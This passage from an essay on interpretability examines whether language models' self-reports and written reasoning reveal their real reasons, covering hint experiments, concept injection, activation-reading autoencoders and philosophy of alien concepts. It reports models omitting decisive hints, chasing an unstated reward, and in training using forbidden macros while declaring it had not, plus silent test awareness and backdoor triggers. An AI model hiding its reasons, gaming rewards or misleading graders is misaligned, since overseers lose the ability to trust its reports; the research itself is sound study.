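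When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method does give 95, so it justifies the answer, but it isn't the method the researchers found in the network.

Claude probably learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. A network can predict text that contains sums by using any method that gives the right digits. To predict text in which people explain sums, it has to talk about carrying, but nothing in this training forces the explanation to match the method. The researchers traced the sum through a stand-in network, which might have missed a step, but that possibility isn't evidence that Claude carried the one. Claude's saying that it did is weak evidence, since it would probably have said so whether or not it had.

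The result concerns only a model's reports of how it computes something. People struggle with this too, and few can say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15. A model might be better at reporting the considerations it acted on, which are closer to what Lucie wants to know.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike Claude's explanation about carrying, which came after the sum, this reasoning can help produce the answer, because the model computes each new token partly from the text it has already written. If the reasoning contains every consideration that mattered, people could learn the model's reasons by reading it.

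Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models report the reasons for their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

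Comparing the two versions of a question shows that the hint made a difference, without anyone having to look inside the model. The design resembles the stocking experiment but has a better control, because the researchers can ask the same model the same question again with only the hint removed. The rest of a model's stated reasoning may be true even if it omits the hint. But if a model wrote three paragraphs about Lucie's income and left out the address that decided her score, she would come away with the wrong reason even if every sentence were true.

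Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. The behavior depends on small details of the wording, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the version of the model that customers use.

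In a second example, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the task instructions prohibited macros (short stored routines). The model used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had used none. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but a tool for reading its activations produced descriptions of misleading the grader. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that written reasoning had become harder to use for monitoring its models.

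### Planting a concept and asking about it

Unlike these studies, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) directly tested whether a model can detect its own internal states. To alter those states, Lindsey first recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a concept, then subtracted its average activations on prompts about other concepts to get a vector for that concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

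Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence must run inside the model, because a model that keeps writing about bread could infer from its own text that it is thinking about bread. The model must also register that it is in the state, not just name the concept. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about" and add "love" without having registered anything. Lindsey therefore first asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all, since the push toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

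At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the setup. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave an answer suggesting introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

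So the model sometimes has a kind of access that the clerk lacks. Twenty percent is low, but lucky guessing is unlikely because there were no false alarms. It is less clear how much of the report comes from this access. When Opus 4.1 noticed a vector for text in capital letters, it added that the thought seemed overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments, prompted by the way he described the experiment.

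In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
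| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, most often apples. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "violin" for "cello". In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. This improved its naming much more than its detection, so the two seem to rely on different processes.

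Their control questions give reason to be cautious about any "yes" from a model in this condition. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real because Qwen claimed to detect its own injections more often than it gave these answers. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection.

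The ability also depends on training. In a 2026 study of open models, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues found that it was absent before the training that turns a network into an assistant, and strongest when the model spoke as the assistant. Lindsey likewise found no useful detection in Claude models without this training.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on reasons. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model said it was an accident. But if he injected the vector for bread into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent an explanation of how the sentence had brought it to mind. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. Opus 4.1 therefore had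 real privileged access to something like an earlier plan but made up the reason for it, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

Another approach is to test whether a model knows itself better than a well-informed outsider does. Lederman and Mahowald cite a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that some smaller models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language. Models' self-knowledge therefore seems patchy, and success on one subject is little reason to trust what a model says about itself on another.

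### The part of a model that can reach words

Why would a model be able to report some of its states and not others? Gurnee and colleagues offer an answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens gives each token its own direction in the activations, which pushes the model toward saying it. They define the **J-space** as the set of activations that someone could build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25:

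h_J = Σ cₜ vₜ, with every cₜ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Here vₜ is the direction for token t, cₜ is how much of it to add, and k is the maximum number of directions used. For each activation, the researchers find the closest point in J-space and treat the remainder as outside it. The J-space part of an activation might be mostly "spider" with a little "legs". This part never accounts for more than about 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

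To test whether the J-space is special, the researchers split the vectors for many concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of a typical vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. While it did so, they swapped its choice for another item. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 percent of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

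This helps explain the results with planted concepts, because a concept can be strongly present in a model and still be unavailable for report if little of it lies in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues injected J-space directions, the model named the right concept in most trials. This doesn't refute Lederman and Mahowald, because Gurnee and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought, and they used Claude rather than Qwen or Llama.

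The J-space also contains some of the considerations a model acts on. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space even though the word hasn't been written. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is the best evidence so far that a model could report some of its real reasons, because the representation that steers the answer is also in a form the model can put into words. But the model may not report those reasons when asked, as the reward for even numbers shows.

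Other considerations never pass through the J-space. Claude can continue a passage and break the lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the current line already has. No numbers appear in its J-space while it does this. If a researcher asks how long a line is, numbers appear, and Claude answers, for example, 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changes the answer to 65 but does not affect where Claude breaks its lines. So the count Claude reports can differ from the count it uses. If Claude explained a line break by saying that the line had reached 46 characters, the explanation might well be true, but Claude would have arrived at it through a different process from the one that produced the break.

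The split between what is and isn't in the J-space may also explain the case of 36 and 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reach the top of the lens in that order. It could state these results, but how it gets from 4 and 17 to 21 may be as inaccessible to it as the parallel routes were to Haiku. Nobody has shown, however, that Haiku's routes lie outside the J-space. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction between what people think and how they come to think it.

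Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They infer that writing out the steps did work that the J-space would otherwise have done. Written reasoning is therefore a more trustworthy record when a problem is too hard to solve without it. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, the model could use the hints without working anything out.

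How far the J-space extends is still unclear. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it shows that "spider" and "legs" are both present but not how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues also decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. Misbehavior that training rewarded often enough might become as automatic as breaking lines of text, and so not appear there.

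### Turning activations into text and back

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) rewrites an activation and then rebuilds it from the rewritten form, as a sparse autoencoder does, but an NLA uses ordinary text. Because it writes whole sentences, it can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model under study.

1. They run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through for most of their Claude models.
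2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer from which h came. It reads z, without seeing the original text or h, and outputs its best guess ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.

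The second copy is there because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the description right or wrong directly, as Anthropic explains in its own summary of the method. Rebuilding the activation is a substitute test. The researchers score it by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of texts written by another Claude model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

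These descriptions have already proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In the odd-number experiment, the researchers edited a description, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the unmentioned reward was among its internal reasons.

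NLAs also detect suspicions that a model doesn't put in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to transcripts of Opus 4.6 taking 16 different tests. On 10 of the tests, the NLA described the model as recognizing a test at least once in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never said so. They consider these figures useful for comparing tests, but not for measuring how strongly the model held a belief. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the NLA sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

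An NLA is close to a self-report, since a copy of the model does the describing, but it has two advantages over asking the model directly. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and infer what it must have been thinking, as the shoppers did. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it should have less to build a story from. Its training also rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, not ones that sound reasonable or innocent. Astral Codex Ten objects that asking a copy of a model whether the model is plotting against you has obvious flaws, and that the copy is itself a black box. The way researchers train the copy partly answers the first objection, but nothing so far answers the second.

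### Whether a good reconstruction is an explanation

A description can let someone rebuild an activation without accurately conveying what the activation means. The clearest sign is that the descriptions contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that does not appear in the text. Such errors are common, and further training did not make them less so. They usually fit the topic, which may be why they lower the reconstruction score so little. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens.

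A description with a high score can also leave out what matters. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and the part of a concept that controls what a model can report accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of that concept's variance. The two figures measure different things, but together they show that a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. The description could entirely miss the consideration that tipped Lucie's score.

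Even a perfect score would not show that a person can get the same information from the descriptions, because the reconstructor might read the text differently. Two large networks could develop a private code in which, for example, the number of commas carried the message. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the score rose while the descriptions turned into garbled text that the reconstructor could use but no human could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think a private code would probably emerge if training went on long enough.

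*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) distinguishes locating a representation from interpreting it, which is useful for understanding these results. Researchers can find a pattern, change it and measure the effects without knowing what it represents. On this reading, the reconstruction score measures how much information survives the translation into language. Checking whether a human reader has understood the translation requires a different test, such as using it to predict what the model will do on a new input. For example, a description indicated that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet in a poem with "rabbit". Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference, expecting a new rhyme. They got one about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

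An NLA also describes only what is present at one layer and one token, and can't show which steps produced it. If an NLA had described Haiku's activations while the model added 36 and 59, it might have mentioned a sum in the nineties and a last digit of 5, but someone would still have had to trace the circuit to learn that two separate paths produced them.

There may also be information that no verbalizer can express. Suppose someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such a model may be unable to state the phrase, even though other methods can detect it in the network, and they are unsure whether an NLA would do better. The phrase could be ordinary, and anyone who found it by those methods would understand it at once.

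## Concepts that humans may be unable to form

A model might contain patterns that researchers can find and measure but can't understand, because no human has the concepts that the patterns stand for. Such patterns differ from a secret trigger phrase, which is hard to find but easy to understand.

Lacking a concept is common and usually temporary. Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), while English speakers can call both "blue". An English speaker who moves to Moscow soon learns the difference. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of an electron, and teenagers now learn it at school. An alien concept would be one that a model uses but no human could understand, however well someone explained it.

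Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two overlapping sets, the machine's concepts (C_M) and the human's concepts (C_H). Humans today lack the concepts in C_M that fall outside C_H, but they could acquire some of them with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The alien concepts (C_A) are the ones they still could not acquire. A pattern that nobody can name may be a concept humans lack today, but researchers need a further argument to place it in C_A. The network that multiplies modulo a prime looked patternless until researchers tried the right frequencies, which shows how easily they can mistake a concept they haven't yet grasped for an alien one.

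### McGinn on closed minds

Philosophers were arguing about concepts beyond human reach long before they had language models to study. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, and humans, whose brains also evolved, may be closed to other real properties.

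McGinn thought that humans cannot form a concept of the property of the brain that produces consciousness, though he saw nothing magical about that property. People know about consciousness through introspection, from which they learn nothing about brain tissue. They know about the brain through their senses, with which they perceive an object in space but never consciousness. Scientists often get beyond what they can observe by positing hidden entities, but McGinn argued that they posit only what they need to explain their observations, and that explaining observations of a brain will only ever require more physical properties. They therefore cannot infer the property that links the brain to consciousness.

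His general premise is plausible, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans the ability to form every possible concept. But his particular argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because it relies on a gap between two sources of knowledge, neither of which can reveal the property in question. SmartCredit has no such gap. Even if nobody can interpret a pattern in the sixth layer, a researcher can still write down exactly how it depends on Lucie's finances.

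Daniel Dennett made a different objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The monkey that can't understand the answer to a question about electrons can't understand the question either, whereas humans understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. Researchers who find an unexplained pattern can likewise ask what it tracks. This gives some reason to hope that they could understand the answer, but it doesn't guarantee it, since a five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and be unable to follow the explanation.

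### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of untranslatable concepts is confused.

1. A set of concepts belongs to a language, in which speakers say things that are true or false.
2. People can tell that some activity is a language only by interpreting it, which means working out what the speakers believe and what their words mean.
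3. So nothing could be evidence that an activity was a language and also that nobody could translate any of it.
4. Nor can anyone fall back on the thought that its sentences are true but untranslatable, because people grasp what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by way of translation. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

On partial failures of translation, Davidson argued that an interpreter can't understand speakers at all unless she assumes they are right about most things. If she then can't translate a particular sentence, she can suppose either that the speakers have a strange concept or that they have a strange belief about something familiar, and nothing forces her to conclude that the concept is strange.

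Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. General relativity would be true there, but nobody could understand it. A Davidson in that world could argue that it made no sense to speak of truths beyond his people's understanding, and he would be wrong. This seems to me a decisive objection to inferring that something isn't a concept because we could never recognize it as one.

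Davidson's second step is also weaker for neural networks than for foreigners, because researchers can remove a pattern from the activations and see what happens to the output without translating anything first.

A follower of Davidson still has a good reply, based on Harding's condition that a pattern represents a property only if it can also misrepresent that property. A researcher can test for misrepresentation by inserting the pattern where the property is absent, but only if she can say what the property is. An untranslatable pattern could therefore pass the test for use, but researchers couldn't test it for misrepresentation this way, so a skeptic could fairly call it a cause of the output rather than a concept.

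In domains where success is easy to measure, researchers may be able to detect errors in an AI system's concepts without understanding those concepts. Suppose a pattern inside a chess program, which researchers cannot name, usually appears before the program gains an advantage, but a few unusual positions also trigger it and lead the program to lose. Researchers would have reason to say that the pattern was triggered in error in those positions, even though they could not say what the error was.

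Even if Davidson was right about everything, he ruled out only a completely alien mind. Language models write fluent English, so nobody needs to worry about that. The realistic worry is that a model might have a few strange concepts but otherwise be easy to interpret. Davidson allows for this in his remarks on partial failure, and warns only against being too quick to claim to have found such a concept.

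### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are *universal explainers* who can understand anything that any other being can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to universality in computing. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so computers differ in speed and storage but not in which computations they can carry out. Similarly, a mind that is good enough at creating explanations would be able to grasp any explanation that another mind could. On Deutsch's view, an alien or an AI might think faster and remember more than humans, but humans can make up that difference with computers. He regards the claim that some things are inexplicable to people in principle as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

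*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) describes Deutsch's fairly demanding standard for explanations, which is that a good one is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, but another god or another mood would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis and the geometry of sunlight, and changing almost any part of it would make it fail.

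I don't think that universality in computing supports Deutsch's conclusion. Humans can carry out any computation, but this shows only that they can run any network. Someone who multiplied out all of SmartCredit's weights would still not know why Lucie scored 550. Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a computation, so humans could run that too. But if they worked through another mind's understanding on paper, step by step, it isn't obvious that they would share it. John Searle made much the same point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese.

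Deutsch's claim also covers only things that have an explanation. Some of what a network does may rest on many small regularities, each useful in a few cases, with no principle behind them. Elton argued that machine learning models work largely this way, by interpolating between nearby training examples. That can't be true of all networks, since the one that adds modulo 113 learned a general method. Where it is true, a universal explainer could find only the regularities themselves, so her failure to explain the network wouldn't be evidence that her understanding is limited.

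### Explanatory Optimism, stated exactly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a conjecture about AI. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable", provided the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The Weak Principle covers only "most important behaviour" of such an intelligence.

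The proviso "implicit explanatory knowledge" restricts the claim to systems that have learned something about how their subject works, which excludes a network that has only memorized its answers. The phrase "explanatory complexity class" is modeled on computer science, where complexity classes group problems by the time or memory they require, but nobody has yet defined the explanatory version. The Strong Principle would be true by definition and uninteresting if the class meant whatever humans can explain, and it would be as bold as Deutsch's if the class included every possible mind. Until someone defines the class, it isn't clear what would refute either principle.

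Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the "most" in the Weak Principle by the share of variance explained, but this share is a poor guide to what determines an output.

They leave it to other researchers to make both principles precise and then prove or refute them. They argue that interpretability research needs something like the Weak Principle, because the field could not proceed if people couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, and to change direction if someone disproves it, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

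### Counting the properties of a network

Pierucci and colleagues come closest to proving the opposing view. They define a *xeno-representation* as a distinction that a model uses but that no human concept adequately captures, and they use a counting argument to show that such representations could exist.

A tiny network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. For the purpose of counting, a property of the network is just the set of states that have it. "Unit 3 is on" is true of 512 states, and "Exactly two units are on" is true of 45. A set chosen by tossing a coin for each state is also a property, though not a useful one. Each state can be in or out of a set, so there are 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits.

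For a network with infinitely many possible states, the argument goes like this:

1. Every set of internal states is a possible property of the network.
2. By a theorem of Georg Cantor's, an infinite collection always has more subsets than members, and so the properties are too numerous to arrange in a list, even an endless one.
3. Every human description, in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols, and someone could arrange all finite strings in an endless list.
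4. Therefore some possible properties have no description.

Real networks store their numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states and step 2 doesn't apply. In the ten-unit network, every property can be described by a list of 1,024 ones and zeros that marks which states have it. But most properties have no description much shorter than that. There are fewer than 2^1,000 strings of ones and zeros with under 1,000 digits, so fewer than one property in 16 million can have a description that short, even though a 999-digit description is only 25 digits shorter than the full list. The list also grows very quickly as units are added. With 300 units, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

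### Why the count does not reveal alien concepts

The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a row of ten light switches, which also has 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties. Nobody thinks the switches have concepts that humans can't express. The count includes every distinction someone could draw among the states, but only those the system itself draws can be concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They write that most of these divisions are arbitrary cuts, accidental correlations or noise, and that a pattern is a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the computation. They say that whether trained models use any distinction outside the human repertoire is an empirical question.

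I think the properties that are hardest to describe are also the ones a network is least able to use. Suppose another unit multiplies the value of each of the ten units by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. By setting the weights and the threshold, training can make this unit detect fewer than 2^100 of the 2^1,024 properties, and each of those has a short description, namely the ten weights and the threshold. Further layers can detect more properties, but the relevant part of the network's file still describes how it detects them. A network would therefore have to be astronomically large to detect a property whose shortest description is an astronomically long list.

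Even so, not every property that a network uses is easy to understand. No one can grasp a description made of a million weights as a concept. But the obstacle would then be the description's length, and the count gives no further reason to worry about that.

Besides, people can have a concept of something without being able to describe it. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The count covers only what people can put into symbols, and they learn many things from examples without ever putting them into symbols.

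### Patterns that researchers can find but not interpret

If counting can't settle the matter, researchers have to examine the representations themselves. Pierucci and colleagues count a representation as *identified* once researchers can locate it and change it with reliable effects, even if they can't yet interpret it. Suppose a pattern in SmartCredit lowered the score of one applicant in fifty, and removing the pattern raised those scores again. The bank could label the pattern, measure it for every applicant and delete it from the network without being able to tell Lucie what it represented about her.

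One proposal is to check a candidate xeno-representation for three signs: the pattern recurs across many contexts, intervening on it changes what the model does, and attempts to describe it produce weak or conflicting labels even though the pattern stays the same. Researchers would ask what the pattern means only at the end, so that the search doesn't start from a human concept. Verbal tools such as the Jacobian lens and Natural Language Autoencoders wouldn't be enough, because they identify what a model's states have in common with human language.

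Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in a piece of music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that alters the result of a computer program. People would call this something like "a broken expectation", but the feature might follow a more exact rule than that phrase captures. In another, researchers steer a model gradually from its pattern for love toward its pattern for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Both patterns are lists of numbers, so there is always a midpoint between them, but Pierucci and colleagues say it is of interest only if the model's later computation treats it as something in its own right.

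An alien concept would likely produce conflicting labels, the last of the three signs, but so would an ordinary concept that nobody has thought to try, two ordinary concepts mixed together, or a poor labeling method. The multiplication network would probably have shown all three signs while researchers were analyzing it with the wrong frequencies.

The word "xeno-representation" is also ambiguous. Pierucci and colleagues introduce it as a stronger possibility than an idea humans were unlikely to think of, which suggests something people can't learn. Yet they define it by what is *available* to humans, and they hope researchers will move from locating such patterns to partly translating them and, where possible, understanding them. A pattern that people come to understand was never an alien concept, but it could still fit their definition, as *goluboy* could have if no human language had a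 word for it.

### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Interpretability researchers have reported finding patterns for refusal, truth, sentiment, geographical location and many other things that people already had words for. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that models think in human concepts, because the methods would have turned up human concepts in any case. Probes and steering vectors can find only properties that a researcher chose in advance, and people usually judge even a sparse autoencoder by whether they can find sensible names for its features.

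A neural network can organize information in an enormous number of ways, so it is odd that everyone who looks inside one finds concepts familiar to humans. Some researchers compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrials. Their explanation is that nobody has done an unbiased survey of the concepts inside these networks.

Researchers are biased toward features they can interpret, and this may do more harm than causing them to miss patterns. Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned simple formal languages. Some of the resulting features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. A researcher who stopped after finding a satisfying label for one of these features would have described something the network hardly used.

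But if a method is biased, we can conclude only that we could have missed something. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studied sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concluded that no sea creature was less than two inches long. Because smaller creatures would have slipped through the net, his catch could not show whether they existed.

If AI systems have concepts that humans can't form, a sensible place to look for them is in systems that learned without human examples. Language models learn from text that humans wrote, and further training rewards them for answers that humans like, so human categories should make up much of their internal organization. Systems that learn from one another are under less pressure to use human categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite two studies of such systems. In one, by Kottur and colleagues, cooperating agents invented codes that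 worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In the other, by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents started with human language and drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. However, a code that people can't read may still express ordinary ideas, as an encrypted message does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in it, such as material advantage, and found many of them, as one would expect from a method that starts with human labels. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later set out to find concepts that human players did not have, and then to teach players those concepts.

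The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and rates some as better than others. The researchers searched for a direction that used as few of the activations as possible, and along which the activations scored higher throughout the better-rated continuation than throughout a worse-rated one. This step used no human labels.

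A search like this turns up a great deal of rubbish, so they applied two filters.

To filter for *teachability*, the researchers trained a second network, the student, on positions in which the concept was strongly present. They kept the concept only if the student then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. A direction that reflects noise or a peculiarity of a single position should fail this test.

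To filter for *novelty*, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in games between humans. They discarded the concept if the version built from AlphaZero's games wasn't more accurate.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new positions than of the original ones.

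This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. The system had no human teachers, the novelty filter removed concepts already present in human games, and the grandmasters improved on positions they hadn't seen. Being able to apply a concept to new cases like these is part of what full comprehension requires.

The study's most obvious limit is its size. With four players, it is hard to rule out that some of the gain came from getting used to this sort of puzzle. Strong players also learn from any good analysis of a position, so they may have picked up several useful ideas without acquiring the particular concept that the direction in AlphaZero's activations represented. Players can also choose good moves without being able to say what makes them good, and a grandmaster who plays the right move for his own reason gets the same mark as one who plays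 it for AlphaZero's reason.

I think the teachability filter matters most for the question of alien concepts. The researchers had good reason to use it, because they didn't want to waste grandmasters' time on noise. But it meant that they tested only concepts that a student had already learned from a limited set of examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that are hard to teach, the filter would have removed many of them. The study therefore shows that humans can grasp some of what is new in AlphaZero, but it wasn't designed to test whether they can grasp all of it.

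Chess is also a favorable case for understanding an AI's concepts, because grandmasters have spent their lives playing the same game as AlphaZero and know when a game is won. People might have neither advantage when trying to understand a concept that a language model used to decide which of two legal arguments to present.

### New words for a model's concepts

No one named the concepts that the grandmasters learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and suggest inventing words, or *neologisms*, for the ones that one side has and the other lacks.

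To create a new word, the researchers add one list of numbers to those a language model uses to represent its tokens. They train only this list, using examples of the behavior they want the word to stand for, and leave the model's existing weights unchanged. If this works, they can put the word in an ordinary instruction, and the model responds to it as it would to a word already in its vocabulary. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers to a repeated request more varied.

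People already have concepts of length and variety, so neither word named anything unfamiliar. The demonstrations show that a model can learn a precise new word while the rest of the model stays the same. The harder part of the proposal is giving people a word they can use for a concept that only the model has.

In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord and the same two colleagues made some progress on this by asking the model what a new word meant. Its definition of a word trained on incorrect answers mentioned a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. Like any self-report, the definition could have been made up, so the researchers gave it to the model in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

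Sometimes this led to what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that look unrelated to the neologism to a human reader but have the same effect on the model. These synonyms are among the few concrete signs that a model groups meanings in ways people don't. They fall well short of an alien concept, though, because people can describe what the word makes the model do, even if they can't see why it has that effect.

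Pierucci and colleagues describe a neologism as identifying a pattern without interpreting it. A name can still help people interpret the pattern, because they can practice using the name. Children learn "fair" and "silly" from examples and corrections long before they can define either word. If a person heard a neologism in a few hundred contexts and could then predict how the model would respond to it in new ones, that would be decent evidence that she had acquired the concept.

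### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

Some researchers think that if any capable system that learns about the world ends up with roughly the same representations, humans may well share them, because humans also learned about the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the first half of this argument, that networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

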